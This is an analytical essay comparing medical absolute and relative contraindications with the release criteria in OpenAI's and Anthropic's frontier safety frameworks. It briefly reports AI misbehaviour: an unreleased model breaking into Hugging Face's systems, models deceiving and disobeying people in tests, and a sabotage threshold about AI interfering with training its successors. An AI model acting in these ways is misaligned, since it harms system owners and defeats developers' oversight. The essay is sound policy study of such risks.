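# Absolute and relative contraindications as a model for frontier AI release decisions

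## What contraindications and release gates are

In medicine, a contraindication is a condition or circumstance that makes a treatment inadvisable for a patient because of the harm it could cause. Its counterpart is an indication, the disease or purpose for which a clinician would use the treatment. An absolute contraindication rules out the treatment by itself. A relative contraindication counts against the treatment, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and precautions can sometimes reduce the risk.

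Companies that build the most capable AI models make a similar decision whenever they finish one. They decide whether to release it, to whom and with what protections, and about a dozen of them have published policies for doing so. The medical distinction suggests a way to organise the criteria in those policies. There would be a few criteria, any one of which would forbid release, and others that the developer would weigh.

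### The two kinds of contraindication

*Contraindication* (2025), a MedlinePlus reference page from the US National Library of Medicine, uses isotretinoin in pregnancy as its example of an absolute contraindication. Isotretinoin is an oral drug for severe acne that other treatments have failed to clear. *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from the drug's makers (IPMG), describes an extremely high risk of life-threatening birth defects from any amount of the drug, even over a short period. Upsher-Smith's *Full Prescribing Information*, the US label from one manufacturer, states that no prenatal test can accurately show whether the drug has harmed an exposed fetus, so careful monitoring would not make the treatment acceptable.

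Isotretinoin nevertheless stays on the market, because the contraindication applies during pregnancy and other patients can still take it. To keep the drug from pregnant patients, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a registry called iPLEDGE. Under it, only certified prescribers and pharmacies can supply the drug, and patients who could become pregnant must first have a negative pregnancy test. IPMG reports fewer than one pregnancy per thousand such patients since the programme's twelfth year, but there were still 184 pregnancies with certain or possible exposure in its sixteenth.

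Pregnancy is a relative contraindication to X-rays. Radiation can harm a fetus, but the Radiological Society of North America points out in its *Statement on Safety of the Developing Fetus in Medical Imaging During Pregnancy* (2025) that a missed or delayed diagnosis may threaten both the woman and the fetus more. The radiologist, the patient and the doctor who ordered the scan therefore weigh the risks and benefits case by case. With standard precautions, an X-ray away from the abdomen and pelvis poses no significant risk to the fetus, but a physicist should calculate the fetal dose for an unusually complex procedure with high radiation. If the benefit outweighs the risk, the scan goes ahead, and the radiologist uses the lowest dose that still gives a usable image.

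Authorities use different terms. On US drug labels, "contraindication" means only the absolute kind. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guidance document for manufacturers, puts risks that don't rule out a drug's use, including reactions that can kill, under "Warnings and Precautions" and tells manufacturers to keep phrases such as "Do not use" out of that section. The British National Formulary, the standard prescribing reference in the UK, lists relative contraindications as "cautions". *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* (2026), from its publisher, Pharmaceutical Press, describes these as situations where a doctor may prescribe after careful thought about the added risk. Cautions can also add up, so an older patient with low blood sodium may need caution with the antidepressant paroxetine,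 and more caution if another of their drugs also lowers sodium.

Authorities can classify the same case differently. MedlinePlus treats aspirin for someone taking warfarin, another blood thinner, as a relative contraindication. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is a contraindication?* (2026) explains both kinds of contraindication but gives warfarin simply as a reason to avoid aspirin.

### A judgement made in advance

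An absolute contraindication can look like the point at which weighing stops. In the FDA's scheme it is the result of a weighing that someone has already done. The FDA advises manufacturers to contraindicate a drug where the risk, counting both its likelihood and its severity, "outweighs any potential benefit to any patient" in the situation concerned. The rule behind the guidance, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), speaks of patients "for whom no potential benefit makes the risk acceptable". The comparison is therefore with the most that any patient in that situation could gain, and an average benefit is beside the point. If even the patient with the most to gain should not take the drug, the prescriber has no need to repeat the calculation for everyone else. (The FDA also sets a test for the evidence of harm, which must go beyond a theoretical possibility.)

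Under the US rule for the labels of older drugs, two drugs that are equally harmful to human fetuses can fall under different headings, depending on how much good each can do and what else the patient could take. The eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling* places a drug with good evidence of fetal harm under "Contraindications" if the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit, for example because safer drugs are available. The drug may instead belong under "Warnings", for example because it treats a life-threatening disease for which safer drugs do not work.

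Isotretinoin also shows that such a judgement can come early. According to an FDA slide presentation, the drug received the strictest pregnancy category, whose definition included "No benefit of use in pregnancy", in 1982. The first report of a malformed infant after exposure came in 1983.

Deciding in advance spares a doctor from having to reopen the question with an insistent patient. But the decision is only as good as its description of the situation it covers, and a description that is too broad will deny treatment to someone who should have had it. The decision can also become outdated, for example when the safer alternative that partly justified a prohibition is no longer available.

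### From capability to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Its developer may have a safety framework, which is a published policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The first dates from September 2023. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments vague enough to make a company's decisions hard to predict.

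Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires a response. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sets one at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This threshold is defined in terms of uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of doing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. The baseline matters because a model that adds a lot to the tools of 2021 may add much less to those of a later year.

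This kind of threshold describes what a model can do, not how much harm will follow. Aviation regulators can set a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand the faults well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that AI developers lack comparable data and so mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk.

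Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. Some are sets of expert-level questions. Others are uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Anthropic used both kinds to assess its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model on biology.

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the next step is to consider safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from that capability. For example, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), monitor use, limit access, or protect the model from theft. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and it can be considerable. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes tests in which sophisticated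 attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Risk can also mean total risk or marginal risk. Total risk is all the risk a release carries, while marginal risk is only what the release adds to a world that already contains other models. A model that matches its competitors could have a high total risk but a low marginal risk.

A release gate is a decision point that a model must pass before its developer makes it available. In outline, the developer evaluates the model, compares the results with its thresholds, applies safeguards if the model has crossed one, and then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. An absolute criterion rules out release by itself if the model triggers it. A relative criterion counts against release, and the developer weighs it with other considerations. An override is a decision to release a particular model despite a triggered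 criterion, while a revision is a change to the criterion itself.

### The forms of release

Release comes in several forms, and a model may pass through more than one of them:

- **Internal use.** Only the developer's staff run the model. This can still require protection: OpenAI's framework demands safeguards during development for its highest threshold, whatever the plans for release.
- **Restricted access.** The developer offers the model, or some of its abilities, to vetted users only. iPLEDGE is a fair medical parallel.
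- **Public access through the company's servers.** Anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the service.
- **Downloadable weights.** The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work. Other people can then run it on their own machines, alter it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the international safety report, notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

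The same model could be acceptable in one form but not another, much as a drug can be safe at one dose and dangerous at a higher one.

### The two systems side by side

| In medicine | In a release decision |
|---|---|
| Patient | Society |
| Treatment | Release of a model in a particular form |
| Patient's history and test results | Results of capability evaluations |
| Prescriber | Developer |
| Absolute contraindication | Absolute criterion |
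| Relative contraindication, or caution | Relative criterion |
| Precautions, such as a lower dose | Safeguards |

Comparing a model's release to a medical treatment is reasonable as long as the developer can still withdraw the model. The comparison looks doubtful for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them.

The comparison between patient and society is less exact. A patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk of a treatment and can consent to it, although in the isotretinoin case the fetus bears a risk it can't consent to. Releasing a model may benefit its users and harm people who never used it.

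Comparing a patient's history to evaluation results is doubtful for a different reason. Doctors know from long experience what a severe reaction to a drug means for the next dose. There is no comparable experience with evaluation results, and CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that pre-deployment tests do not always predict how a model behaves in the real world.

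The comparison between prescriber and developer may be the least convincing part of the analogy. A prescriber normally neither makes the drug nor writes its list of contraindications. Pharmacist's Letter's *whether it's legal to prescribe against a contraindication* explains that US prescribers may legally go against that list, though doing so increases their liability risk. An AI developer builds the model, writes the criteria in its own framework, runs many of the tests and earns money from the release.

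## Which current release criteria forbid release and which are weighed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now has a criterion that forbids release whatever safeguards the company adds. Most of their criteria forbid release only until the safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic also weighs the risk that remains against the benefits. Both companies used to have firmer rules. (The count covers only these two. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks of their own.)

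Whether a criterion is absolute or relative depends on what would still allow the developer to release a model that has triggered it. If nothing would, the criterion is absolute, as pregnancy is an absolute contraindication to isotretinoin. If better safeguards would, it is absolute until the safeguards suffice. If the developer could instead point to the model's benefits, or to competitors whose models are just as dangerous, the criterion is relative.

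### OpenAI's fixed line of 2023

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, that December. It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each category had four levels, from "low" to "critical", each with a written description. In cybersecurity, a "medium" model made attackers much more productive at key tasks, while a "high" one could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help.

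OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on each model with and without its safeguards, which it then called mitigations. It could deploy a model only if the scores with safeguards were "medium" or below in every category, and could continue developing it only if they were all "high" or below.

A model initially rated "high" could still reach users if safeguards lowered its rating to "medium", and OpenAI listed limiting deployment to trusted parties as one possible safeguard. The rule was therefore absolute only until safeguards were sufficient. It still came close to an absolute contraindication because OpenAI had put the threshold in writing and the rule made no allowance for a model's benefits or for what competitors had already released.

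Other parts of the same document were less strict. In one passage, OpenAI said only that it was "aiming to keep" the risk after mitigation at "medium" or below, and it called its risk levels speculative and expected to refine them. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on each model, although the board could overrule it. The ban on further development exempted work that made a model safer.

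### From a score to a judgement

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) abandoned the scores. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by testing a version that almost never refuses, so safeguards, which it assesses separately, no longer affect that finding. Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

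OpenAI had a good reason to separate the two. Its earlier method, which it now calls "flawed", was to repeat the capability evaluations on the safeguarded model. A model that refuses the test questions will get a low score, but an attacker who gets past the refusals can still use its full capability. Under version 2, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each with safeguards. For each safeguard, it then chooses a measure of effectiveness and the level the safeguard should reach.

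For misuse, OpenAI can rely on any of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm is too great, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Its suggested evidence includes attacks by hired experts, rewards for members of the public who find a way past the safeguards, and the time it takes to fix a known weakness. OpenAI describes all of this as illustrative and does not say how effective the safeguards must be.

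The evidence OpenAI asks for has probably improved, but its framework no longer sets a fixed limit on what can be released. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that sufficiently minimising the risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous capability at any level, so stating it settles very little. That seems right. "Medium" was also a vague standard, but an outsider with the test results could at least compare them with a published description. To predict a decision under version 2, the outsider would need to know how much risk OpenAI's reviewers are willing to accept.

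Those reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the leadership appoints. In judging whether the safeguards are sufficient, they consider:

- how capable the model is
- what severe harm could follow
- how well the safeguards work
- how much risk already comes from other companies' models

The list leaves out benefits, but its last item makes marginal risk a factor. Safeguards that were insufficient one year could therefore be sufficient the next if other companies had released dangerous models in between.

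The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and can make it without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI also added an explicit exception based on competitors' releases. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, so it could not release a model with no protection at all. The exception adds a relative consideration to a rule that had none in 2023.

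### The halt at the Critical threshold

The strongest wording in version 2 applies to Critical capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In self-improvement, one test is whether the model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. In all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

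The halt ends once OpenAI has specified the standard, so this criterion is less absolute than it looks. No outside body has to agree, and the capability does not have to become less dangerous. After that, a Critical model must meet much the same requirement as a High one, except that its safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The prohibition is a placeholder for a standard that did not exist in April 2025. OpenAI first applied the threshold in September 2026, to its model Astra, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

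The descriptions of the levels changed between the two versions as well, and not all in the same direction:

- **Cybersecurity.** In 2023 a "critical" model had to be able to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 "many hardened real-world critical systems" was enough, which is easier to reach.
- **Biology and chemistry.** In 2023 a model was "critical" if it enabled anyone at all to create a known threat. The 2025 description of Critical leaves this out. It covers highly dangerous new threats that an expert develops with the model's help, and threats that a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce without human intervention. Help for novices with known threats now counts as High.
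- **Persuasion.** In 2023 OpenAI could not deploy a model that, after mitigation, was as persuasive as someone capable of changing a whole country's opinions. In 2025 it removed the category, because it judged that these risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.
- **Nuclear and radiological threats.** OpenAI moved these to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical thresholds.

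A developer can therefore remove a prohibition by changing the definition it depends on, without changing the sentence that forbids release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework again, to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. By then, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) dated most of the existing framework to December 2023, but at least the rule on releases is from April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published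 the new version by early December 2026, so this section sorts the criteria in version 2.

### Anthropic's move to weighing

Anthropic's initial position was much the same as OpenAI's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This prohibition is absolute until the safeguards are sufficient.

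Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, citing a collective action problem among developers. Version 3.4 took effect in July. Its central table lists, for each of four capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the industry column, the standard is a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what other companies do.

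The gap between the columns varies. The lowest threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. At this threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security against theft, and it expects to meet the industry standard as well. This commitment still works as a release rule, because releasing a model without those protections would break it.

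A model reaches the next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic recommends that the industry use protections that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat. It thinks this would probably mean security at about the fourth level on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

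A third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage important work, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. Anthropic expects to be able to argue that its models will not do this, but it commits only to reporting on their capabilities, their behaviour and its monitoring, and no particular finding would stop a release.

The fourth threshold is automated research and development. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that is likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic clarified in July that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company's plans at this level include ambitious security projects and logging all critical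 development work, but it does not guarantee how safe such a model would be.

Under the policy, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits in every case these commitments leave open. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The reports do not accompany each release, but Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

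The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and any deployment plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. This is a sensible precaution, because a company can easily persuade itself that a risk is acceptable when others are already taking it. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess outcomes, so they could find that Anthropic had failed to weigh risks and benefits but would not judge how well it had weighed them.

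### Delay that depends on competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 keeps part of the old pause rule in two commitments to delay, both of which apply only to models past the automated research threshold.

In one case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

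The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic must then delay until, as far as it can tell, its overall protection is at least as good as theirs.

If instead two competitors have models at this level and only one protects its model well, Anthropic has no lead and its competitors do not all have strong protections, so neither commitment applies. The gap is presumably deliberate, because Anthropic changed the policy out of concern that careful developers would pause while careless ones went ahead. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but a contraindication that worked this way would bind a doctor only if no other clinic had the drug or if all the others were handling it carefully.

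### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both rely on developers' own safety frameworks. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The European code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

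OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a developer can formally accept or reject risk. OpenAI compares the model with a set of risk tiers, considers the scale and probability of harm in light of its safeguards, and adds a safety margin. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, it does not deploy the model without further measures that sufficiently minimise the risk. If it accepts the risk, it records why, along with any foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Later reviewers could check that record when circumstances change.

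The rule is absolute until safeguards suffice, but "acceptable" is no more exact than "sufficiently minimize". The rule covers a broader range of harms than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped along with persuasion, is a category again. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not described any tiers for it, so there is no threshold for a model to exceed.

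The two OpenAI documents also treat the most dangerous models differently. The top tier for cyber offence in OpenAI's legal framework has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, but only the latter includes an instruction to halt development. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond its legal duties. Anthropic likewise calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with Senate Bill 53 in separate documents. If California enforces only the framework that a company has published to comply with the law, it may be unable to enforce the firmest promises of both companies.

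### The criteria sorted

| Policy | Trigger | Consequence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (replaced) | "High" risk or above after mitigation | No deployment until risk is "medium" or below | Absolute until safeguards suffice |
| Anthropic, 2025 (replaced) | Capable of catastrophic harm | No training or deployment without adequate measures | Absolute until safeguards suffice |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High capability | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise risk | Absolute until safeguards suffice, with competitor exception |
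| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical capability | Development halts until a standard exists, then safeguards must meet it | Absolute until safeguards suffice, with competitor exception |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Residual risk above acceptable levels | No deployment without further measures | Absolute until safeguards suffice |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Either chemical and biological weapons threshold | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Absolute until safeguards suffice |
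| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Automated research threshold | Delay until protections are strong enough, in two competitive situations | Absolute until safeguards suffice, in those situations only |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Potential for sabotage in high-stakes settings | Reporting and risk assessment | Relative |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Catastrophic risk remaining overall | Comparison with benefits | Relative |

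None of the criteria is truly absolute. Of the seven entries still in force, five forbid release until safeguards are sufficient, and two are relative. Competitors' behaviour can loosen or switch off three of those five.

The replaced policies had no absolute criteria either, if "absolute" means that no safeguard could ever be enough. The current policies let more considerations count in favour of release. In 2023 OpenAI had to reduce a model's risk to a described level. Now its reviewers decide what is sufficient, taking other companies' models into account, and Anthropic can argue that the benefits are worth the risk.

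### How exact the thresholds are

A criterion that forbids release is useful only if people can tell when a model has triggered it. Stelling and colleagues examined this when they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their ideal framework, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each threshold for a measure of danger with a threshold for a measure of the safeguards. If the danger reaches its threshold and the safeguards fall short of theirs, the company pauses.

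All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company deciding to lower them.

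The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerances and thresholds. Borrowing from competitors would therefore help a company much more with its governance than with setting its tolerances and thresholds.

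These scores need some caution because the assessors judged whether commitments were present in the documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Scoring was also partly subjective, and a young field will look poor next to industries with decades of accident records. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. The current version is more open about the weighing involved but still sets no numerical limit on the risk Anthropic will accept.

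## Checking how well the evidence behind a criterion is validated

The central objection to borrowing contraindications from medicine is that a patient's history is better-validated evidence than a model's test results. If a criterion needs well-validated evidence before it can rule out a release by itself, AI developers may have few criteria that qualify, or none.

The objection is partly right, but many contraindications also rest on thin evidence, and the evidence about AI is much stronger for some risks than for others. Judging the evidence for each criterion separately makes more sense, and the FDA has a standard for doing so.

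### The FDA's three classes of evidence

Besides comparing risk with benefit, the FDA asks how strong the evidence is that the drug causes the harm, and it distinguishes three classes:

- **Observed reactions.** Patients taking the drug have had the reaction, and the causal link is well established.
- **Anticipated reactions.** Nobody has yet had the reaction with this drug, but there are data that point to it. Either the drug's pharmacology, chemistry or class makes it appear highly likely that the drug causes the reaction, or animal studies raise substantial concern about humans. The label should admit that the reaction has not yet occurred.
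- **Theoretical possibilities.** These rest wholly on theory, with no supporting data, and cannot justify a contraindication.

A warning requires weaker evidence than a contraindication. A manufacturer needs only reasonable evidence of a causal link, such as a higher rate of the reaction than with a placebo, or a reaction that stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when they resume it. A warning about an anticipated reaction requires that the reaction seem likely, while a contraindication requires that it seem highly likely.

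The anticipated class matters most for AI because it lets the FDA act on data before anyone has reported the harm, as it did with isotretinoin.

### Where AI risks fall

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The OpenAI model did break into Hugging Face, so harm on that scale belongs in the observed class. An attack that met OpenAI's definition of severe harm would still be an anticipated reaction, based on the skills models have demonstrated and the smaller intrusions they have already carried out.

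There is no known case of mass casualties from a pathogen made with a model's help. The evidence consists of the information models can provide about biological weapons, which is roughly equivalent to a drug's pharmacology, and uplift trials with harmless organisms, which are roughly equivalent to animal studies. This evidence is enough to classify the risk as anticipated, but it is less clear whether it justifies a contraindication, because the trials so far suggest a modest effect.

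Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it. Models have deceived and disobeyed people in tests, but the step from such behaviour to a permanent loss of control relies mainly on argument, so the catastrophe belongs close to the theoretical class. Someone who regards the tests as a fair equivalent of animal studies would place it one class higher, and much of the disagreement about this risk is about whether that comparison is fair.

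| Risk | Main evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a company's systems | A real incident | Observed |
| A cyberattack causes severe harm | Demonstrated skills and smaller incidents | Anticipated |
| A model helps a novice make a biological weapon | Knowledge tests and uplift trials | Anticipated, with modest support |
| Permanent loss of control | Misbehaviour in tests, extended by argument | Between theoretical and anticipated |

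AI developers have good reason to act on weaker data about catastrophic risks than the FDA would accept for drugs. Drugs usually harm patients one at a time, so doctors can learn from the first few cases, whereas the first case of a global catastrophe might leave nobody in a position to learn from it. But developers should still exclude theoretical risks that have no data behind them, because anyone can describe a theoretical catastrophe for any model, and a rule that accepted such descriptions would forbid every release. A developer can respond to a theoretical risk by running experiments to produce the missing data.

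### Stroke: entry rules that became contraindications

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. Alteplase, which the FDA approved for stroke in 1996, can dissolve the clot but can also cause bleeding in the brain. Doctors therefore check a list of exclusions before giving it. For many years most of that list came from the entry rules of a single trial by the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke.

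According to Washington University in St. Louis (2018), the researchers recruited patients at 37 hospitals and gave the drug within 180 minutes of the first symptoms. They excluded, among others, anyone who had had a stroke or serious head injury in the previous three months, or major surgery in the previous 14 days.

Rules like these protect participants and make a trial's results easier to interpret, but researchers learn nothing about the people they exclude. *Scientific Rationale for the Inclusion and Exclusion Criteria for Intravenous Alteplase*, a review by Demaerschalk, Kleindorfer and colleagues for the American Heart Association, traced many of the exclusions further back, to trials of clot-dissolving drugs in heart patients and to basic science papers. An exclusion could therefore pass from a heart trial to a stroke trial and then into a guideline without anyone testing whether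 it was right for stroke.

The list kept many people from getting a drug that reduces disability. In one study that Demaerschalk and colleagues cite, only 29% of patients with ischaemic stroke would have been eligible even if all of them had reached hospital in time. Specialists also disagreed about which exclusions were absolute. In a survey of 47 experts in one research network, the exclusions they would set aside varied widely.

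The evidence behind individual exclusions varied just as much. By the time of the review, studies had shown a clear benefit in older patients, people with diabetes and people with severe strokes, all of whom doctors had once hesitated to treat. But nobody is likely to run a trial of alteplase in patients who have recently had brain surgery, so that exclusion will probably always depend on common sense.

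In February 2015 the FDA revised the drug's label to fit its definition of a contraindication, without examining any new data. It removed many of the restrictions or made them less specific because no known hazard justified them. The list became shorter because the FDA applied a different standard to the same evidence. Demaerschalk and colleagues were unhappy with the change and urged doctors to follow the association's guidelines and the review by Demaerschalk's group instead of the new label.

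The latest US guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), has loosened the list further. It sorts the conditions into three tiers: those where the benefit generally exceeds the risk of bleeding, relative contraindications and absolute contraindications. The table below compares these tiers, as set out in Guideline Central's pocket edition, *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), with the 2007 exclusions that Demaerschalk and colleagues list.

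| Condition | 2007 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major surgery | Excluded within 14 days | Relative within 10 days, for surgery outside the brain and spinal cord |
| Bleeding in the gut or urinary tract | Excluded within 21 days | Relative within 21 days |
| Heart attack | Excluded within 3 months | Relative within 3 months, for the type called STEMI |
| Aneurysm | Excluded | Benefit probably exceeds risk, if in the brain and unruptured |
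| Brain tumour | Excluded | Absolute if inside the brain tissue; benefit probably exceeds risk if outside it |
| Platelets below 100,000 per cubic millimetre | Excluded | Absolute |

Some of these changes are recent. The 2019 guideline still excluded patients who had had gut bleeding within the past 21 days, according to *Acute Reperfusion Therapies for Acute Ischemic Stroke*.

Prabhakaran and colleagues base the new tiers' gradient of risk on expert opinion and limited data. They also colour the table by risk, and in their note on the colour for the greatest harm, which presumably marks the absolute tier, they write that it "remains unsupported by clinical evidence". Some absolute contraindications are even worded as unknown risks. Guideline Central describes as unknown both the safety of treating patients with very low platelets and the risk of bleeding in patients taking antibody drugs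 for Alzheimer's disease. An unknown risk would be unlikely to qualify as a contraindication under the FDA's standard.

Better evidence is hard to get once a rule is in place, because doctors treat few of the patients it covers. The main trials excluded people taking anticoagulants, which reduce clotting. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a national study in which 22,977 stroke patients who had recently taken one of the newer anticoagulants arrived early enough for treatment. Doctors gave a clot-dissolving drug to only about 2,207 of them, and only 25 of those were known to have taken the anticoagulant in the previous 48 hours. The treated patients had no higher risk of serious brain bleeding, but their doctors had presumably chosen those who seemed safest to treat.

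### Beta-blockers: a plausible contraindication that was wrong

Stroke doctors inherited untested rules. The old rule against beta-blockers in heart failure was better justified, but it still turned out to be wrong for most patients.

Beta-blockers slow the heart and weaken its contractions by blocking the effects of adrenaline and related hormones. A failing heart seemed to depend on those hormones, and a patient who started on a full dose could quickly get worse. For decades, doctors therefore treated heart failure as a contraindication to beta-blockers. The rule would have met the FDA's present standard reasonably well, because doctors could predict the harm from known pharmacology and had seen some of it.

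Swedish doctors reported in 1975 that seven patients had improved on beta-blockers, but large randomised trials were needed to change ordinary practice. In the CIBIS-II trial, published in 1999, 2,647 patients with moderate to severe heart failure received either a placebo or gradually increasing doses of the beta-blocker bisoprolol, starting low. After an average of 1.3 years, 17.3% of the placebo group had died, compared with 11.8% of the bisoprolol group. The MERIT-HF trial, published the same year, tested another beta-blocker, metoprolol, in 3,991 patients and found annual death rates of 11.0% on placebo and 7.2% on the drug. The organisers stopped both trials early because the benefit was already clear.

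Beta-blockers are now a standard treatment for chronic heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly. They are still contraindicated for patients whose condition is acutely unstable. Doctors were right that a full dose could cause harm in the first days, but they wrongly assumed that years of treatment on a gradually increased dose would be harmful too.

AI developers could make the same kind of mistake. A model that finds software flaws may help attackers at first and defenders later, once they have used it to repair their systems. Testing how well it finds flaws would not show which effect was larger. Cardiologists could settle their question with a randomised trial, but a developer cannot release a model to half the world and withhold it from the other half, so a mistaken release criterion could stay in use much longer.

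### How accurate patients' histories are

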